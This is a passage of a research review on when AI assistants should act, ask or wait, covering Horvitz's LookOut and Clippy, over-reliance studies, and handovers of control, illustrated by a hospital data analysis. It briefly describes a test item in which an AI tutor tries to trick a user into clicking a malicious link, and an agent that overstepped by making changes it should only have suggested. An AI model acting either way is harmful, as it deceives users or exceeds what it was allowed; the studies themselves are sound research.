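The assumption about hurry found little support in a related setting. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of invented emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. An email's urgency barely affected their choices, while the effort of writing it mattered a good deal. The participants were choosing which emails they wanted help with, and nobody interrupted them, so hurry may still affect when people want help. Still,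 an assistant might do better to look for laborious tasks than for deadlines.

LookOut also had to choose its moment. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. They took longer over longer messages, and the relationship was S-shaped: the delay grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off at some seconds for the longest messages. LookOut held back its offers for about as long as users normally took to read. It could also fit this curve to one person's habits, or wait for a fixed time if the user preferred. The paper reports no experiment on whether any of this made people faster or happier. (Later researchers have timed suggestions to programmers, as "Assistants that write code" describes.)

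A companion paper, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), compared the harm of delaying an alert with the disruption of interrupting. The assistant could wait ten minutes to ask about the undated stays while the analyst finishes a paragraph, as long as the managers haven't yet acted on the rate.

Today's agents can also work while they wait. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between preparing material out of sight, suggesting it for review and acting without confirmation. The study presented scenarios to 30 people, who often turned down help that competed with what they were doing but accepted it when the agent did the work overnight, even if the results needed correcting. Participants' trust fell sharply after an agent overstepped once, for instance by making a change it should only have suggested, even though the outcome was correct. In Horvitz's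 terms, *u*(A, G), the utility of acting when the user has the goal, can be well below 1 even when the system does the job properly.

### The Office Assistant

Horvitz had earlier led research on a help system for Microsoft Excel. In Horvitz, Breese and colleagues' *The Lumière Project* (1998), a statistical model used signs of trouble, such as a search through several menus followed by a pause, to estimate the probability that the user would welcome help. When that probability passed a threshold set by the user, a small window appeared with a suggestion. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology.

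Before building the system, the team had experts play its role. The experts sat in a separate room, watched Excel users' screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental program. Bad advice set users back because they took it seriously and began trying out the features it described. The experts then assumed they had guessed the user's goal correctly and sent more of the same advice. An AI that proposes analyses could fall into the same loop. If it suggests comparing readmissions by ward and the analyst tries it out of curiosity, the AI may infer that the analyst cares about wards.

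In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character based on this research and best known as the paperclip Clippy. The product left out the part of Lumière that decided when to interrupt. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the statistical model ran only when users asked for help, while fairly simple rules made the character appear with tips. His group had worried that this would distract people.

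Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor who studied how people treat computers, wrote in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that Clippy offered help with writing a letter whenever a user typed "Dear", however many times the user had refused before. "Dear" is good evidence that someone is writing a letter but poor evidence that they want help, and a refusal is evidence that they don't. If the probability of wanting help starts at 0.5, and people who want help refuse an offer 20% of the time while those who don't refuse it 95% of the time, a single refusal lowers the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or about 0.17. With the utilities in the table, the Assistant should ask the first time and then keep quiet.

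Microsoft (2001) turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP, and a product manager said the software had become so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary. Clippy didn't use Horvitz's rule, so its failure isn't evidence against the rule or evidence that the rule would have made Clippy succeed.

Nass also tested a version of Clippy that asked whether its advice had helped and, if the user clicked "no", offered to send Microsoft an angry email about its help system. All 25 people who tried it liked it, although the advice was no better. An assistant's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it helps.

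### From meetings to analyses

Horvitz's *p* is the probability that the user wants something done. When the hospital analyst typed a request for the readmission rate, that probability was close to 1, so under the rule the AI should have gone ahead. But the analysis was wrong, and the rule doesn't account for that possibility, because *u*(A, G) is a single number for acting when the user has the goal, whether or not the system does the job well. This was reasonable for LookOut, since a user can see at once that a meeting is on the wrong day, and even a bad guess leaves the calendar open near the right place. A wrong percentage can't be spotted at a glance, and it doesn't bring the analyst closer to the right one.

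One way to extend the rule is to break *u*(A, G) down. The following is an illustration and not part of Horvitz's paper. Let *q* be the chance that the analysis is right and *d* the chance that someone catches an error if there is one. A right analysis is worth 1, an error that someone catches 0.5 and an error that nobody catches 0. Then

*u*(A, G) = *q* + (1 − *q*) · 0.5*d*.

If the analysis is right 80% of the time and the analyst catches half the errors, acting on a wanted analysis is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and the act-or-wait threshold rises from 0.45 to about 0.53. If the analysis is right only half the time and nobody catches errors, acting is worth 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 0.83. If it is right only 40% of the time and nobody catches errors, acting is worth no more than leaving a wanted analysis undone, so even certainty about the analyst's wishes would not justify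 acting.

Checking can make up for a good deal of unreliability. If the analysis is right half the time but someone catches every error, acting is worth 0.75, as much as an unchecked analysis that is right three times in four. But checking takes time even when it finds nothing. If each check subtracts 0.1 from the value, the threshold in the 80% case rises from 0.53 to 0.59. The scale also gives too little weight to serious mistakes. A missed error that leads a hospital to cancel its follow-up visits may be far worse than having no analysis, which would raise the threshold further.

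Asking "Would you like a readmission rate?" does not prevent these errors. In the 80% case, the unreliability lowers the values of acting and asking first by 0.15 each, because the assistant runs the same analysis if the analyst says yes. The threshold between asking and acting therefore stays at 0.70. The threshold between waiting and asking rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because offering a less reliable analysis is less useful.

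A question about the analysis itself is different because it can raise *q*. Suppose again that the AI has a 50% chance of being right and nobody checks. Asking what a blank discharge date means raises that chance to 90% but carries a penalty of 0.15, so asking is worth 0.75, against 0.5 for going ahead. Without checking, such a question is worth asking whenever it adds more than 15 percentage points to the chance of being right. If the analyst will later catch half the errors, it has to add more than 20, because the analyst would have caught some of the mistakes it prevents.

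Several recent systems for large language models make this kind of calculation. *Value of Information* (2026) has a model estimate how much the answer to a possible question would improve its later decisions, then subtract the burden on the user. REVOIR, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), keeps beliefs about what an ambiguous request means and simulates how much better it would do after asking. The burden of a question may also depend on what else the person has to do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several tasks need the same person's attention, so an agent that looks for an answer itself leaves more of that attention for the other tasks. The agent may also be able to do work that doesn't depend on the reply while it waits.

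*When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites work by Suri and colleagues that separates uncertainty about what the user has specified from uncertainty in the model's predictions. The analyst can resolve the first kind by explaining which stays should count. The second kind is harder to resolve by asking, because the analyst may not know whether the code joined two tables correctly, so someone will have to test the code.

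All of these methods depend on the AI noticing that there is something to ask. If the hospital AI assigns no probability to a blank date meaning a transfer, it will calculate that asking about blanks has no value. This seems to be the most serious limit on the approach for data analysis. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) warns that a system that proactively transforms data may silently impose assumptions, and the assumptions it never considered are the hardest for it to ask about. An expert could steer the AI with less effort by writing notes on what blank fields mean than by reviewing every step.

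Learning from what users accept can make matters worse. LookOut stored a message as relevant if the user went to the calendar soon after reading it. That is a sensible way to learn who wants a calendar, but an analysis AI that learned the same way would record the 10% readmission rate as a success because the analyst accepted it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey, explains why acceptance rates alone cannot show whether such a system is worth having, and calls for evaluations that include long-term benefit and what would have happened without the intervention.

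### Who sets the utilities

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds for asking and acting themselves. Lumière had a "volume control" that let users choose how much it bothered them. Setting a threshold directly means choosing how bad an unwanted action is compared with a missed chance to help. Someone who sets the act-or-wait threshold at 0.8 is treating the unwanted action as four times as bad, because 0.8 / 0.2 is 4. Few users would think of the threshold this way, and some might change it if they did.

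Designers can also misjudge how much each kind of error bothers users. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built a scheduling assistant, much like LookOut, that highlighted meeting requests in email. They tested two versions, each of which classified 10 of 20 messages correctly. One wrongly highlighted eight messages and missed two requests, while the other wrongly highlighted two messages and missed eight requests. The researchers expected people to prefer the version with fewer false highlights, but the 325 people in the analysis rated that version less accurate (58% against 71%) and were less willing to use it. The researchers think this was because people could easily ignore a false highlight but had to enter the meeting by hand when the assistant missed a request. If unwanted help carries a penalty of only 0.1 in the earlier example, the act-or-wait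 threshold falls to about 0.14.

That result probably doesn't carry over to finished analyses, where a false alarm can take an hour to check. It may carry over to small warnings, such as a note in the margin that 100 stays have no discharge date. Such a note is as easy to ignore as a highlight, so an AI could reasonably show many of them.

An assistant can't always rely on asking users what they want, because they don't always know. The participants in Lai and colleagues' study ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, although it hardly affected their choices. A rule that used their stated priorities predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly worse than one that gave all four features of an email equal weight (58.9%). A rule based on their behaviour reached 61.3%. These results are a reason to check stated preferences against behaviour, but the differences are small and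 no rule did very well, so they hardly justify ignoring what users say.

Horvitz's utilities measure what is good for the user, but a mistake in an analysis may harm someone else. An interruption disrupts the analyst's work, while much of the harm from a wrong readmission rate falls on patients, and an analyst with a deadline may set the AI to interrupt less often than the hospital would like. It would make sense to let the analyst decide how often routine offers appear, and to let the hospital decide which doubts the AI must always raise.

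### Acting on hidden probabilities

Shneiderman had accepted clever algorithms only if users could predict what the system would do, and Horvitz's rule makes that hard. Two emails may look much the same to the user, but if LookOut assigns one a probability of 0.69 and the other 0.71, it asks about the first and drafts an appointment for the second. Adjusting the thresholds to how focused or hurried the user is makes them more sensible, but it also makes LookOut's behaviour even harder to predict.

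In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied how predictable and how accurate an adaptive interface was, and found that improving either made users more satisfied. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive features more. Giving up some predictability for accuracy may therefore help users, but the lost predictability still detracts from their satisfaction.

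LookOut's manual mode offered a partial remedy. It could put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would have stepped in, and users who pointed at the icon saw what it would have done. This let them learn when and how LookOut would act before they allowed it to. Kocielnik and colleagues found that adding a slider to their assistant helped people feel in control, with ratings of control averaging 5.6 out of 7 with the slider and 4.7 without. But those people had only just seen the slider and hadn't yet done a full task with it. Moving a threshold also doesn't show users the probability that the system compares with it.

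The probabilities may be wrong as well as hidden. The threshold is correct only if they are calibrated, meaning that users want help in about 70% of the cases the system puts at 70%. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a modern version of the rule. Their system makes an offer when the probability that the user will accept it exceeds

*C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *p*<sub>need</sub> · *C*<sub>FN</sub>),

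where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missed help and *p*<sub>need</sub> the probability that the user needs help. If the need is certain, this has the same form as Horvitz's threshold. With his two costs at 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.45 for a certain need and 0.63 for a need at 50%.

On 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and daily life, about 23% of the full system's offers were unwanted, compared with about 52% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 without the rule. But the adjustable threshold can do worse than a fixed one when the estimates of need are not calibrated. Fu and colleagues tested ways of setting the threshold in isolation, using uncalibrated estimates. On F1, a measure that rewards making wanted offers and avoiding unwanted ones, a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 81, the adjustable one scored 70, and one based on the two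 costs alone scored 47.

A fixed rule, such as stopping to ask before discarding more than one record in twenty, is easier to predict than a hidden probability. If the AI doesn't ask, the analyst knows that it discarded at most 5% of the records. An AI that follows a hidden probability may stay silent because it found nothing odd or because it was confident in how it handled something odd, and the analyst cannot tell which. Under fixed rules, the AI would sometimes ask needlessly, and it would miss errors that affect few records. Fixed rules seem a good choice for doubts that an organisation can name beforehand, and calculated thresholds could cover the rest.

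### The guidelines of 2019

Twenty years after LookOut, Horvitz and a group of mostly Microsoft colleagues produced 18 guidelines for products with AI features, published as *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). They drew on 168 recommendations from research papers, industry guidance and public articles, and grouped the guidelines by when they apply: at first use, during the interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. Eight of the 18 correspond to Horvitz's principles, including timing services to the user's situation, making unwanted ones easy to dismiss, and asking the user or doing less when in doubt. Others address the worry about hidden probabilities more directly, by having the system make clear how well it works and why it did what it did.

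Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products, including email, navigation and shopping services. The practitioners found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. One of the guidelines that products broke most often was to explain why the system did something. The study shows that designers can recognise the guidelines in real products, but it did not measure whether following them helps users.

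The guidelines contain no utilities or thresholds. The team wanted each one to be short enough for a designer to check by looking at an interface, and dropped some that were difficult to observe there. This makes the guidelines much easier to use than Horvitz's formula. But a designer who confirms that a product asks the user when it is uncertain still doesn't know whether it treats enough cases as uncertain. One practitioner remarked that the guideline about asking when in doubt was hard to judge without using a product for a long time.

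An early draft of Amershi and colleagues' guidelines had a separate one about "informing the user when to take control". They folded it into the guideline about doubt after finding few examples of it in the 13 products and features they first inspected. Most of those products recommended, filtered or searched for things, and a user who disliked a suggestion could ignore it. An AI that carries out an analysis in many steps gives the user fewer such chances, so it matters much more that it can recognise when to hand over the work.

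## Over-reliance and who proposes first

The case for expert steering assumes that experts can see an AI's proposal and still judge it independently. Researchers usually test this by giving people suggestions, some of them wrong, and comparing their decisions with those of people who work alone. People over-rely on an AI if they follow it when it is wrong and would have done better without it. They under-rely on it if they reject or ignore it when it is right.

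### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals about the hospital's data, and 80 of them are sound. One analyst accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 60 of the sound proposals and all 20 bad ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but the second analyst has made 40 wrong decisions and the first has made none. Even accepting all 20 bad proposals doesn't prove over-reliance, because the analyst might have made the same mistakes alone.

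A useful measure therefore needs a comparison group without AI help, and it has to separate the items the AI got right from those it got wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) do both in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They treat people's mistakes on items the AI got right as under-reliance. They measure over-reliance by checking whether, on items the AI got wrong, people with its help make more mistakes than people without it. The table gives invented results for an AI that is right on 80 of 100 items.

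| People's accuracy | 80 items the AI got right | 20 items the AI got wrong | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| With help | 85% | 30% | 74% |

Let *q* be the share of items the AI gets right, *B* the benefit of its help on those items, and *H* the harm on the others. The overall change in accuracy is

*q* · *B* − (1 − *q*) · *H*,

which here is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points. These people over-rely on the AI and still do better with it than without it. They also under-rely on it, since they get 15% of the items wrong when the AI had the right answer. If the AI were right only 60% of the time and they treated it the same way, its help would lower their accuracy by 3 points. They break even when *q* is *H* / (*B* + *H*), or two-thirds.

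Unlike Green and Chen's measure of influence, which shows how much a suggestion changes people's answers, this one shows whether the change improves them. Because it is an average, a harm of zero could mean that nobody followed the AI's mistakes, or that the AI misled some people and prompted as many others to correct themselves. Researchers can tell these apart by asking each person for an answer before and after the AI gives its own, but asking beforehand may itself change how much people rely on the AI.

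### Thirty pilots and an uncertain forecast

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared three ways of dividing the initiative between a pilot and a computer. Thirty pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute flights that were heading into storms. Each learned one version of a planning tool, then worked through the same four flights while thinking aloud.

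In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking points on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer found the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and proposed a route as soon as the flight appeared, assuming that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no rain. Ten pilots used each version, and the pilot made the final decision in all three.

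The researchers picked the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose the computer's weakness. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a narrow gap between two severe thunderstorms. A western route was better, because Texas storms are volatile and these two could well have merged. The table shows how many of the ten pilots with each version chose the computer's route, or went the same way round the storm, on each of the four flights.

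| Flight | What the computer proposed | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | A reasonable route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | The more efficient way round | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | A poor route between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | The faster way round, with some risk | 5 | 5 | 7 |

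A separate report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the counts are four pilots and one. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the third flight. If the two designs were equally good, the chance of a gap at least that wide would be about 30% by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the automatic proposal did harm.

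The think-aloud records are more informative. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the constraints version, so they did not simply accept what the computer gave them. Several looked at the computer's eastern route, produced a western alternative, and rejected it because it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the eastern route without checking it as carefully or considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved.

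One pilot began by comparing the computer's route with the original one before looking at any weather. He chose the eastern route, then said in the debriefing that he preferred the western one. Another pilot, who used the sketching version and got no proposal from the computer, also ended up on the eastern route. He picked his route one leg at a time, avoiding the nearest storm at each step, and said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. The comparison group matters because some of the four pilots who accepted the computer's poor route might have chosen it without the proposal.

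Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" a rather shallow label because a designer can't tell from it what to change. Their best example of a deeper explanation comes from the first flight. To draw a northern route by hand, a pilot had to zoom in on the map and choose where to turn south. He could then see how close an early turn would bring the plane to the storm, which made him wonder whether the storm might move. Six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes stayed farther north than the computer's route. Of the 20 pilots whose computers could search for routes, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine. They had the same weather data but no reason to look closely at the turn.

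Both routes were acceptable on that flight, so nobody's choice was a mistake. Layton and colleagues admit they had not predicted the difference, because they had overlooked the same uncertainty in the forecast when they designed the case.

Like those 18 pilots, the hospital analyst saw only a finished answer. Anyone calculating the rate by hand would have had to decide what to do with the 100 blanks.

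### The cost of making people propose

Working independently led some of the sketching pilots to choose less efficient routes. On the second flight, four of them went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had never opened the display that showed the wind. On the third flight, one pilot avoided the poor route by flying east around the entire storm, but used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues conclude that limiting automation to keep people involved is too simple a rule, since people who are fully involved also make mistakes.

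Reliance can be measured only where there is an agreed right answer, and the fourth flight had none. Going north saved a little fuel and three minutes, but the storm was drifting that way. A third of the pilots thought the extra safety of going south was worth the delay. Neither choice was wrong, so pilots were not over-relying if they accepted the northern route or under-relying if they refused it. Many choices in data analysis are like this. Two competent analysts may treat outliers differently, and an AI that proposes one treatment will probably make it more common without making anyone's analysis wrong.

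The experiment provides less evidence about whether the computer should wait for a request. The constraints and automatic versions differed by one pilot on the third flight, and a pilot who asked for a route without turbulence or rain received the same eastern route that the automatic version proposed unasked. The gap was larger between the pilots who had to draw their own routes and everyone else, so receiving a ready-made answer may matter more than whether the person requested it.

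As a remedy, Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They had not tested this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

Layton, Mccoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, combines the findings on pilots and dispatchers. When the computer made a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation of the problem, it could influence both how they saw the situation and which alternatives they preferred. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them to make a poor decision, despite their expertise in the task. Designers usually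 count on a person "in the loop" to catch the computer's mistakes, but these results suggest that this safeguard can be weaker when the computer makes its suggestion first.

Some later designs for pilots leave out the recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares a system that recommends a decision in an emergency with one that helps pilots assess their surroundings throughout the flight and recommends nothing. A recommendation pushes pilots to reason backward from the computer's answer, and the second system is meant to let them reason forward from the situation.

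### Answering before the AI does

A system can also withhold its recommendation until the person has given an answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi, Horvitz and colleagues, 2022) tested this with nineteen veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in animals' X-rays with the help of an AI. In one workflow they saw the AI's findings from the start, and in the other they had to record a provisional reading first.

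Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI's advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. People can anchor on their own early answer as well as on the AI's, so the procedure seems to reduce over-reliance somewhat but add some under-reliance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right. The radiologists took about as long in both workflows, perhaps because they had to read the X-ray either way.

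Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they take an AI's advice. Their 199 participants had to make pictured meals healthier by replacing a high-carbohydrate ingredient. In one design, participants decided before seeing the advice and could then change their decision. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away.

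People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also worked better, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Nass had shown with his friendlier Clippy that people can like an assistant whose advice is no better. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may well remove the designs that protect users from bad advice.

Requiring the analyst to complete a whole data analysis first would defeat the purpose of using the AI, because the analyst would have to do two days' work before seeing what the AI could do in minutes. But the analyst could make a few important choices first and write them down. Writing down how to treat missing discharge dates takes a minute, and comparing that with what the AI did would have revealed the problem at the hospital. The analyst would still need to know which choices to write down, and an analysis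 may contain dozens that nobody lists in advance, whereas the radiologists had a fixed task for each X-ray.

### Suggestions on hard questions

Newer experiments use language models, and some focus on questions where the model has low confidence, since people should be most useful there. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions ranging from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting a deceptive AI. They recruited more than 420 people online and compared them with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the 122 test questions where the model had the least confidence, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. Other people, who saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, were right 38.3% of the time.

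The improvement came mainly from questions the model had answered correctly.

| People's accuracy | 46 questions the model got right | 76 questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Change, in percentage points | +17.4 (significant) | +5.3 (not significant) |

People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but they still took most of the bad advice, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance.

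By the stricter definition, the averages don't show over-reliance, because on the questions the model got wrong, people with its help did slightly better than people without it. Those who adopted a suggestion on these questions were right 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, but they may have been better at the task to begin with. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain because their margins of error overlap, and mostly wrong suggestions should help less than right ones anyway.

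Individual questions give more evidence of over-reliance. Xu and colleagues went through all 191 low-confidence questions, including those they had set aside for calibration. On 15 of them, both suggestions were wrong and most people with help were wrong too, although most people working alone had been right. Some of these questions concerned humour, where people may have had an advantage over the model. Others were tedious, and people seem to have used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. Each question received only a few answers, so some of the 15 could be due to chance.

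There was plenty of under-reliance as well. On another 20 questions, one of the suggestions was right and most people still answered wrongly. Some had apparently formed a firm opinion while reading a long text. On some hard reasoning and science questions the right answer was often the second suggestion, and people seem to have settled on the first. An AI that offers two options therefore still influences the choice by the order it puts them in. (Analysts also ignore good suggestions, as "Assistants that propose data-analysis steps" describes.)

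The time and skill a person needs to check whether an answer is correct seem to explain much of this pattern. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long story, and least when checking was as much work as answering the question from scratch.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the model break each question into parts, answer the parts it was confident about, leave the rest to people and then combine the answers. This worked on some factual questions, but every final answer to the low-confidence questions about deception was wrong. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the problem into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People could have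 answered all ten correctly without getting any closer to detecting the deception. Setting the questions gave the model more control over the result than any single suggestion would have.

### Evidence without a verdict

A system can help people without telling them what to conclude. Jain and colleagues tested this on fact-checking, using sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers then showed human raters different parts of its output, focusing on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence in its verdict.

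When raters saw everything except the AI's confidence, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had misjudged, and the full display brought no significant gain overall. Because the AI was right on only 60.5% of all the sentences, a drop in accuracy of about 22.5 points on those it misjudged is enough to cancel the 14.7-point gain on the rest.

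Raters who saw only the search results and the selected quotations did better. Their accuracy was 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% without help. This small gain was not significant, but there was no sign of harm. This was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

How the researchers sorted the sentences may partly explain this. They counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it had found were accurate and relevant. Raters who saw only the quotations may have been relying on the sound part of the AI's work.

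Showing raters the AI's verdict alone did no clear harm, but showing it with a confidence score did. This raises doubts about the common advice that an AI should state how sure it is, especially since the scores were fairly accurate and every sentence in this set had a low one. Jain and colleagues also tried a debate, in which raters saw one case for calling the sentence accurate and another for calling it inaccurate, and it neither helped nor hurt. The debate involved twice as much text as any other kind of help, so raters may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and an AI that was better at debating might help more.

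These results changed as people gained experience. In a later round with more practised raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores now made raters significantly worse than they were alone. People who are better at a task have more to lose by following mediocre advice. This suggests that help that benefits laypeople could harm experts, although these raters were practised members of the public rather than professional fact-checkers.

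For the hospital, the equivalent of quotations would be a list of the 100 undated stays, with the ward and admission date of each, and no proposal to drop them. Even an analyst who didn't know about the transfers would see that there was something to decide. Reviewing such a list takes longer than reading a finished rate and wouldn't be practical for every choice in a long analysis, so it makes most sense for choices that could change the result.

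### When it is rational to defer

Following an AI without much thought can be a sensible policy. If the AI is right more often than the person, the person will make fewer mistakes by always following it than by always relying on their own judgement, even though they will accept some of its errors. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of thinking and its likely benefit.

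In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model alone answered 37.7% of the low-confidence questions correctly. Someone who copied its answers without reading the questions would have done about as well as the people who read two suggestions and thought them over (38.3%), and much better than people without help (28.4%).

But deferring to the AI helps only when it is better on the case at hand, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. Jain and colleagues' AI judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 sentences where its judgment was uncertain, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. A rater who had learned only that the AI was better overall would have deferred to it on those sentences too.

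A sensible rule might be to defer to the AI unless its confidence is low. In that experiment, the AI judged the sentences on which its confidence was high, and a majority vote of people who were shown its quotations settled the rest. This combination was 91.3% accurate, better than either the AI or people alone. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on.

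The rule did much less for Xu and colleagues. People were right and the model wrong on 85 of 952 test questions, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 77.8%. The best rule based on confidence reached 69.3%. It sent only nine of those 85 questions to people, because the model was fairly confident about most of the others. On the questions about deception, its confidence carried practically no information about whether it was right. (Pooled results on human-AI teams appear in "When handing over control improves reliability", along with the loss of skill that can follow from constant deferring.)

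Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how long it takes to find one. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a ten-minute check catches half its errors. On average, a person has to spend 10 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 400 minutes on checks to catch one error. If a missed error would do less harm than losing about 400 minutes of work, it is rational not to check. That may be true of an error in a rough chart for an internal meeting. It is almost certainly not true of an error in a readmission rate that decides whether patients get follow-up visits. But the analyst saves the ten minutes while the patients bear the harm, so skipping the check may be rational for the analyst even when it is a bad policy for the hospital.

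An analyst who always defers to the AI is no more useful as a reviewer than one who approves everything unread, however good the AI is. The hospital would do better to drop the general review and ask the analyst about the few things the AI is likely to get wrong. Deference makes least sense when the analyst knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a blank discharge date means.

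## When handing over control improves reliability

Suppose the hospital AI stops at the 100 blank discharge dates and leaves them to the analyst. This is a handover, because control over part of the analysis passes from machine to person while the work is under way. Researchers have studied handovers mainly in cockpits, control rooms and remotely driven robots, where it matters a good deal who can start one.

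Under fixed allocation, the designer divides the work in advance, and neither the analyst nor the AI can change the division during the task. The AI might always clean the data, for example, while the analyst always interprets the results. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected failures to designers fixing its type and level in advance. In adaptable automation, the person can change the division during the task, as when the analyst takes over the cleaning after noticing something odd. In adaptive automation, the machine changes it, for instance by taking over routine checks when the analyst has too many requests waiting. In a mixed-initiative system, either can change it, so they can disagree about who should do what.

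Letting the person decide when to hand over control gives them an extra decision, which tends to come up when they are busiest. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay on industrial plants and cockpits, quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is when they could have used the relief.

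If the machine decides when to transfer control, it needs a way to detect when a transfer is due. In a 1979 study that Bainbridge describes, Chu and Rouse had the computer take over decisions once an operator flying by hand had one other task waiting, or three if the autopilot was flying. Detecting that an analyst has misunderstood a column of data would be much harder for a computer than counting waiting tasks.

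### What a handover has to carry

Whoever takes over needs to know the state of the task, why control is changing hands and how much time they have to act. Understanding the state takes more than a list of readings. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to work out predictions and decisions they would need later. An operator who comes in only when an alarm sounds hasn't done this preparation, and has to act on very little information or spend time catching up.

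For the hospital analyst, a message such as "Missing values found. Continue?" would be a poor handover. A better one would list the 100 stays, give the number of readmissions among the other 900, explain that the file doesn't show what a blank date means, and mention that the managers need the rate by Thursday.

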